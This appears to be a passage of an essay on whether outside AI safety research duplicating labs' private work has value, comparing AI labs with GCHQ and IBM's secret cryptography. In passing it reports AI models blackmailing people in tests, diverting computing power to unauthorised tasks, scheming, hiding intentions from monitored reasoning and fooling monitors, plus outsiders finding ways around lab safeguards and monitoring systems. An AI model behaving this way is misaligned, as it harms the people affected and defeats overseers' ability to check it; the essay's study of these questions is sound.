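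Car buyers pay for their own safety. One reader of the inquiry objected that an AI lab's customers, by contrast, have little reason to pay for a lower risk of global catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk whichever lab they buy from. The inquiry's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a warning sign of worse to come, and also a nuisance that a business would pay to avoid. On this reasoning, a lab has more commercial reason to keep secret a method that makes models reliable at work than research on distant dangers.

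Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent for the second kind. Another reader pointed out that when Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people, many news articles attacked the model. A lab that ran similar tests without publishing them would have avoided those articles.

Labs can also share results with one another without telling the public, as GCHQ did with its allies. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and some advances in capability. As far as the public description shows, the agreement doesn't cover methods for making models safer. The forum's staffing and budget would help show how much work it does, since some industry bodies exist mainly for good publicity.

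### An estimate of what insiders know

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to quantify the insiders' advantage. *How useful is the information you get*, his 2026 essay with Anders, defines it through a choice between two options. Shlegeris could learn now everything he would otherwise know n months from now, or he could have a job at a leading AI company and the private information that comes with it. The advantage is the value of n at which he would find the two equally useful for helping AI go well.

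Shlegeris's median guess is 2.5 months. He says the AI company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he isn't very sure of the figure and would like somebody to survey this properly. The estimate is for someone as well connected as Shlegeris, who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours that most academics do not. A doctoral student with no contacts would presumably gain more from the job.

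He thinks the gap between what employees and outsiders know is largest for safety work itself. Employees know which problems come up when companies train models to behave well, and how the companies deal with them. His main example is character training, which gives a model a particular personality and set of values. Outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do it.

They also lack details of how companies combine safety training with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks successfully. Shlegeris thinks these details could matter for judging the threat from scheming AIs, which pretend to share their developers' aims. One example concerns models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer:

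1. Developers can read the reasoning to look for signs of bad intentions.
2. During training, they may penalise unwanted text in the final answer.
3. The model may then learn to leave such text out of its reasoning as well, even if nobody penalised it there.
4. The reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Outside researchers studying whether such reasoning is trustworthy would want to know how strong this effect is in the best models, but that depends on training details the companies keep private.

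Employees disagree about how much the private information matters. Some have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned inside their companies, while others told Shlegeris that it made little difference. An employee also sees only part of one company. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

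He considers advance knowledge of capabilities less important, and technical advances in algorithms least important of all. But these are the areas in which he can name results that insiders had first:

- OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.
- OpenAI had early work on o1, its first reasoning model, for at least ten months before the release in September 2024.
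- People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model larger and training it on more data.

The third example most closely resembles the cryptography cases, since some researchers had a result privately before others published it. Shlegeris gives no date for the private discovery, so readers can't calculate from his account how far ahead those researchers were. All three examples concern what models can do, although he thinks reasoning models turned out to matter for safety too. None of the accounts here describes a safety method that a lab kept private and outsiders later found. Establishing such a case would require a dated internal document, such as Cocks's note, to compare with the public paper.

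The 2.5 months measures how much Shlegeris would value everything he learned from a job, not how far ahead insiders are on any single result, so it is not a lead like GCHQ's or IBM's. Suppose he normally learns ten useful things a month. The crystal ball would show him 25 things that are about to become known. A job might teach him 25 equally useful things, of which ten will come out next week and fifteen will stay secret for years. He would value the two equally, so his estimate would be 2.5 months even though insiders were years ahead on some results.

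Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink at first. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, so they can no longer hold one back for seven months. Even when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

He thinks this could reverse if AI starts to greatly speed up AI research. A company that pulled well ahead would feel less pressure to release its best models and could use them for its own research instead. Companies might also sell finished applications that reveal less about the underlying model. Each month of delay would then hide more progress, and the public might learn of a safety decision too late to change it. Regulation or pressure from employees could make companies more open.

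### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Some outside evidence now exists on how fast research inside a lab is moving, and on how much of the evidence the lab will release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

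At that speed, 2.5 months bring as much progress as five months used to. Shlegeris had warned that the amount of information in a month of foresight varies, so even if his estimate is unchanged, it may now represent a larger gap.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

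Readers of the published evidence have a much less precise case than METR had. Bot Mutiny reports that the main public measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures could believe that little had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case. That is plausible, but METR also says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to make of it.

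An earlier document shows how omissions can change a conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate of just under two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

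Anthropic's redactions also led to a dispute with the British House of Commons committee on business and science, which asked for the full assessment in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish the material did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

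Some risk reports are not heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text discloses. But the published version of a risk report can omit evidence that evaluators see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists five passages missing from the public version and a private supplement with results from the company's internal monitoring.

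In November, Anthropic withheld evidence about the speed of its research, which matters for safety but is not a safety technique. The assessment therefore gives no example of an insider result that an outside safety researcher might repeat. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have given some idea of how much safety work the company does internally. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

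### What labs have to disclose

Until recently, disclosure depended almost entirely on voluntary promises, so companies decided when a promise applied. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the lawmakers objected to Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. OpenAI had announced that it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

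The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Because evidence about the risks emerges slowly, they may adopt ineffective measures too early, or wait for proof and leave the public exposed.

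The new rules cover labs' internal use of their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to send the state a summary every three months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a company has used a model, including to build, oversee and test other models. Neither specifies what information about internal use companies must provide or how much of it should be public.

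These duties concern the risks that models pose. From Charnock and colleagues' description, a lab could comply with them and still keep a new safety method private. They propose that labs also report which safeguards they use on internal models and whether they have tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Outside researchers would learn more about which problems the labs are working on, though not necessarily how the labs solved them.

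Outsiders given access have found things the labs had missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. In these cases, the first premise, that insiders already had the result, was false. A lab can know a great deal about its own system and still lack a result that matters for its security, as IBM did with linear cryptanalysis.

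## Where the comparison with AI labs holds and where it fails

The fourth premise applies the argument from cryptography to outside AI safety research that repeats a lab's unpublished work. Rediscovery was valuable in cryptography because GCHQ did not use its discovery, IBM used its own without explaining it, and neither was about to tell the public. Repeating a lab's safety work may be more or less valuable than that, depending on how closely AI labs' behavior resembles that of GCHQ and IBM.

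### Motives for secrecy and reasons for release

IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis to protect what Coppersmith calls the "competitive advantage" of the United States in cryptography, an advantage that would last only while others did not know the technique.

AI labs withhold work for commercial advantage, to protect their reputation, or because nobody has time to write a paper. A lab may win customers when a rival's model misbehaves, but it also faces the public anger and regulation that follow. If the misbehaviour is catastrophic, the lab's own staff and customers are among the victims. For most safety methods, a lab therefore has a weaker motive for lasting secrecy than GCHQ or the NSA had. Attacks are an exception, because publishing a way past a model's safeguards gives criminals a tool. IBM had a similar reason for keeping differential cryptanalysis secret.

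GCHQ and IBM explained their work only after outsiders had published. Labs often release results without that prompting, when a team finds time to write or when a product goes on sale. Shlegeris names three technical secrets that mattered for safety and says all three are now largely public. One was that simply scaling up one kind of training for AI agents would not produce enormous gains, which OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders did.

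A lab is therefore much more likely than GCHQ to release a result that nobody outside has found. Finding such a result independently is less valuable, because it would have become public sooner anyway. This does not apply to a method that a lab uses in its products and has no plans to explain. An outside paper could prompt the lab to explain that method, as Biham and Shamir's paper prompted IBM to do.

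### Leads, rivals and departing staff

The documented leads in cryptography range from three months to about sixteen years. Shlegeris puts insiders' overall advantage in AI at 2.5 months, and the two secret models he can date stayed unreleased for about seven and ten months. AI labs' leads are probably much shorter on the whole, but this evidence comes only from secrets that have since become public. A method discovered in 2022 and still secret would not be on his list.

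GCHQ and the NSA were allies, and IBM cooperated with the NSA, so none of them had much to gain by publishing before the others. AI labs are rivals, and any of them might publish first to win credit or attract researchers. If five labs have the same result, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

This matters only if several labs have the result. Shlegeris thinks that few secrets are known across the leading companies but not to the public, and labs can misjudge what their rivals know. He has heard that OpenAI was secretive about how it trained its first reasoning models, yet wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew. A safety method may therefore be known to only one lab, as non-secret encryption was at first known only to GCHQ. But a lab's competitors could start using a published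 safety method almost at once, whereas no rival companies were waiting to build GCHQ's discovery into products.

People moved between secret and civilian cryptography. According to NIST, the National Bureau of Standards hired Dennis Branstad in 1973 to coordinate the development of DES, and he worked on it with former colleagues from the NSA. They still kept the agency's secrets. AI lab employees are far less discreet. Researchers sometimes volunteer to Shlegeris what sound like important company secrets, and he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

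Secrets therefore leak from AI labs more easily than they did from GCHQ, but they do not reach everyone equally. A doctoral student with no friends in the industry hears the gossip last, and is most likely to spend a year on work that better-connected researchers know has already been done.

### Use in products

IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to design DES, whereas GCHQ did not build Cocks's scheme. AI labs resemble IBM here, since they use character training in products with very large numbers of users but explain little about it. A lab's customers can benefit from a method they have never heard of, as DES users did, but developers who don't know the method don't benefit, just as the designers of FEAL didn't benefit from what IBM knew.

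DES users had an advantage over users of AI models because outsiders could eventually test what IBM had done. The cipher stayed the same for decades and its tables were public. An AI lab may replace a model within months, and most leading labs do not let outsiders inspect a model's internal workings. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but Shlegeris notes that even they keep details such as their training data mix private.

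### Doing the work from outside

Outsiders needed very little equipment to match GCHQ. Merkle began as an undergraduate with an idea for a course project, and Biham and Shamir had the complete published description of DES. Outsiders mainly lacked expertise. When IBM submitted DES, almost nobody at a university could analyse it. Schneier writes that nobody outside the NSA could, which is an exaggeration, since IBM's own team had analysed it thoroughly.

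A safety researcher outside the labs may not have access to the model they need to study. For example, to find out how penalising a model's answers affects its private reasoning, a researcher would want to train the same advanced model twice, with and without the penalties. Few people outside the labs can afford that or have the training records. Outside researchers can still run the experiment on smaller open models and question the public versions of the best models.

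Outsiders can therefore develop theory and methods that work on small models as readily as they could develop cryptography, but they mostly cannot produce results about one lab's training of its best model. The fourth premise rarely applies to those results, because outsiders will not duplicate work they cannot do.

### Proof and experiment

Anyone can work through the arithmetic to confirm that RSA decrypts correctly, and a second derivation adds nothing to that proof. Other results are harder to check. In 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. The attack needs about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

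Safety results are usually even less certain, because they concern how particular models behave in particular tests, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. A second experiment is therefore useful even to people who know about the first.

Suppose everyone thinks a new method has a 50% chance of working across different models. An experiment succeeds 90% of the time if the method does work and 30% of the time, by luck, if it doesn't. After one successful private experiment, a lab should raise its estimate to 75%. If outsiders then publish their own success, the public's estimate should rise from 50% to 75%, and the lab's to 90%. So even the lab that had the result first learns something, contrary to the second premise. It learns less if the two experiments used the same models or shared a flawed test.

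### Two invented safety results

The value formula can show how much depends on a lab's plans. Suppose five labs each serve a fifth of the public, and a new way of training models not to cheat on their tasks is worth 2 units a month at each lab that uses it. One lab already uses the method. Outsiders now discover and publish it, and the other four labs adopt it immediately. If these outsiders hadn't found it, the next outsider would have done so two years later.

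In one version of the story, the lab would have published the method itself in three months, while in the other it would have kept using the method without ever explaining it.

| | Lab would publish in three months | Lab would never explain |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit once the method is public | 10 a month | 10 a month |
| Benefit from the first lab's use alone | 2 a month | 2 a month |
| Wait if the outsiders had not published | 3 months | 24 months |
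| Value of the outside discovery | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 × 8 = 192 |
| Value if no lab had had the method | 24 × 10 = 240 | 24 × 10 = 240 |

The outside discovery keeps a tenth of its value in the first version and four fifths in the second. The lab that already had the method gains nothing in either version. In the second, the users of each of its four rivals gain 48 units. Customers of the lab that already had the method might also gain if the method lowers the risk of a catastrophe, since an accident at a rival could harm them.

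These figures hold only if every rival reads the paper and acts on it. If only two of the four did, the discovery would be worth 96 units in the second version. Publication helps only if somebody uses the result, and it may be that few labs would adopt a costly safety method.

The outsiders deserve the same credit in both versions because they solved the same problem without help, even though their work was worth eight times as much in one as in the other. The credit they receive would probably differ, however. Readers would treat the two results as parallel discoveries if the lab's paper appeared three months after theirs, but the outsiders would get all the credit if the lab never explained its method.

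### The dispute over duplicated effort

Some people have worried since at least 2022 that private research makes independent safety work ineffective. As labs publish less, independent researchers know less about which problems matter and which are already solved. One proposed remedy was to let these researchers see private work from a group of labs under a confidentiality agreement, without working at any of them. But academics and doctoral students need to publish, so few could join, and each new member would make leaks more likely.

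Others reply that outsiders need not fear duplicating a lab's private result, because it helps only that lab until someone publishes a version that every lab can use. Outsiders also tend to use different models and methods, so their work tests whether the result holds more generally.

The invented example of the doctoral student at the start of this history shows when each side is right. The obvious project is worth 3 units if no lab has done it, and the obscure one is worth 1. If a lab has the obvious result and will publish it soon, repeating it is worth only 0.3 units, so the student should choose the obscure project. If the lab will never explain the result, repeating it is worth 2.4 units, so the student should choose the obvious one.

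A student who knows that a lab has the result, but thinks the lab is equally likely to publish it or not, should choose the obvious project and expect 1.35 units from it. If the lab said whether it meant to publish, the student could pick the better project in each case and would expect 1.7 units, about a quarter more. The lab could say this without revealing the method, but it would have to admit that it had one. Hellman wanted similar guidance from the NSA in the 1970s and did not get it.

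The pessimists have a stronger case when outsiders base their research on mistaken assumptions about how labs train their models. The research may then be irrelevant to the models that matter, which is worse than duplicating useful work. Outsiders cannot solve this problem by publishing more, because only the labs can correct those assumptions.

### The attack on HAWK

An AI lab recently handled a secret discovery in cryptography quite differently from IBM. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a standard. It relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover the secret key, an attacker had to find a hidden transformation between two lattices.

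Much of the groundwork was public. In *HAWK*, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could at least halve the HAWK scheme's security, measured in bits, but nobody knew of such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview, guided by a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, found one in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The resulting paper (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that the symmetry reduces the attacker's task to searching lattices of little more than half HAWK's main dimension. For the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated work fell from 2^150 steps to at most 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out.

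Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, shared copies with American government and industry partners, and published on 28 July. The designers, who had helped verify the attack, withdrew the scheme the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameter size, would make it uncompetitive.

Meanwhile, other people were attacking the same scheme without knowing what Anthropic had. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a much faster attack that depended on four unproved assumptions. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, spent two days testing it with the help of AI models. His *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded on a toy version of dimension 8, and none of 51 succeeded on one of dimension 16.

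The second figure is weak evidence by itself, because even at the first version's success rate, there would be about a 70% chance of all 51 attempts failing. Better evidence came from a quantity that determines how often the attack has to guess, which rose about 360-fold when the dimension doubled, far faster than the paper's estimate allowed. Cong Ling, a co-author, later accepted that an assumption was wrong and wrote that his team had been "outpaced by AI".

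Hengyi Luo found a separate attack using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Luo's anonymous preprint is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published. Luo's attack uses a different method and reduces the problem less, to dimension 385 for the version where Anthropic's reaches 257. A later paper extended Luo's idea to a harder class of lattice problems. Luo's result therefore still had value despite Anthropic's earlier discovery, because the two were different results about the same scheme.

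Anthropic's lead over Luo was a few weeks, counting from the day it told HAWK's designers. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years and never warned the designers of FEAL. But Anthropic had much less reason to keep quiet. Nobody was using HAWK, the company had no foreign messages to read, and the announcement advertised its model's abilities. Publishing a safety method that gives a lab's products an edge over its rivals' brings no such reward, so HAWK is weak evidence of how labs treat such methods.

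Anthropic also announced some results before releasing the details. Its model could recover the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in less than an hour on a desktop computer when the cipher was reduced from its usual 24 rounds to 13. Outsiders then knew that a practical attack existed, but not how it worked. Ellis's 1970 proof gave his colleagues the same kind of encouragement, but GCHQ kept it from everyone else. An announcement without a method lets other researchers decide whether to wait, look for the method themselves or work on something else.

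### What faster rediscovery does to counterfactual dates

If a rented AI model can find a result in a week, the public will seldom wait long for somebody else to find it. Suppose AI cuts the wait for the next outside discovery from 24 months to three. The discovery that no lab had made, worth 240 units in the earlier example, is then worth 30. The public loses nothing, since it still gets the method early, but each discoverer makes less difference because someone else would soon have found the same method.

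Secrecy also becomes less useful. A lab that hides an attack while it waits for repairs has to assume that criminals or foreign agencies can rent similar models. Anthropic itself asks what researchers should do when a model finds a weakness in a cipher that people already use. If an enemy would probably find the weakness within three months, secrecy leaves at most about three months to replace the cipher, and telling its maintainers immediately matters more than it did in 1974.

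The HAWK attacks show how quickly several people can now reach the same target. Saarinen had a similar success with McEliece, an older scheme that also resists quantum computers. In 2023 and 2024, contestants solved a series of McEliece puzzles only up to the one labelled 83. Saarinen used an attack discovered through AI experiments to solve number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The gap looks larger than it is, because the labels measure only the work of a crude search and the attack works for particular settings. Still, nobody solved the puzzles above 83 while there was prize money for them.

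Counterfactual dates will move more for some kinds of results than for others. Finding a mathematical attack takes little besides a good model and a way to check the answer. Safety experiments may also need access to a lab's systems, a lot of computing power, or months of observing how people use a model. AI can help design and run these experiments, but it cannot give outsiders a lab's private training records.

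Labs also have stronger models than they release, so if a result depends on one of these, outsiders may have to wait until a comparable model is on sale. Saarinen compares the restrictions on the best American models with the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. The comparison fits only in part, because a company can cut off a researcher's access to a model they rely on to think, whereas the NSA could not stop Diffie and Hellman from thinking.

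Checking may also delay the public's gain from a result, because people need to be able to rely on it first. The flawed attack on HAWK shows that a first claim may be wrong. Saarinen refuted it within ten days, so AI speeds up checking too, but Anthropic's experience with AES suggests that discovery has sped up more.

### A misreading of the DES story

Writers on openness in AI sometimes get this history backwards. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that cryptographers share their systems so that many people can look for flaws. It gives the example of DES, where "unnecessary risks arose from the use of substitution boxes", and says this led to the discovery of differential cryptanalysis.

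IBM designed the S-boxes (substitution boxes) in DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, which its team knew about before the government published the cipher. The attack exploits uneven patterns in the S-boxes, but all S-boxes of this size have such patterns, and randomly filled ones are far weaker.

IBM released the complete DES algorithm without the knowledge behind its design, which outsiders took about fifteen years to rediscover. A developer that releases a model's weights without explaining why it trained the model as it did is doing much the same, and outsiders may need years to work out which features make the model safe and which they can change without harm.

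### What two famous cases can support

Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are famous because the public discoveries mattered. If a researcher working in secret and an academic had both found some minor result in the 1970s, hardly anyone would have written about it. The two cases therefore cannot show how often rediscovery is valuable.

Suppose outsiders repeat a hundred secret results, of which 98 are worth nothing and two are worth 1,000 units each. A historian who studied only the famous two would expect far too much of the next one. But the average is still 20 units, so a funder who pays for a hundred projects might be right to support them all, while a student who can attempt only one would most likely achieve nothing. Neither of them can learn the real proportions from two famous successes.

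The cases are also not fully independent, since they come from the same field and decade and the NSA was involved in both. Gross's study of more than 11,000 secret patent applications is a better guide to what is typical, but it measures the harm from secrecy during a war and provides little evidence about software or safety research.

Two cases are enough to refute a universal claim such as the second premise. They also show what to check in a new case, such as whether the insiders use the result, whom that use protects, and whether they would otherwise release it. People would need dated records from the labs to learn how often outside safety research repeats private work and what the repetition is worth. A lab could keep a list of its internal safety results and publish it after a few years, including the results that outsiders found first.
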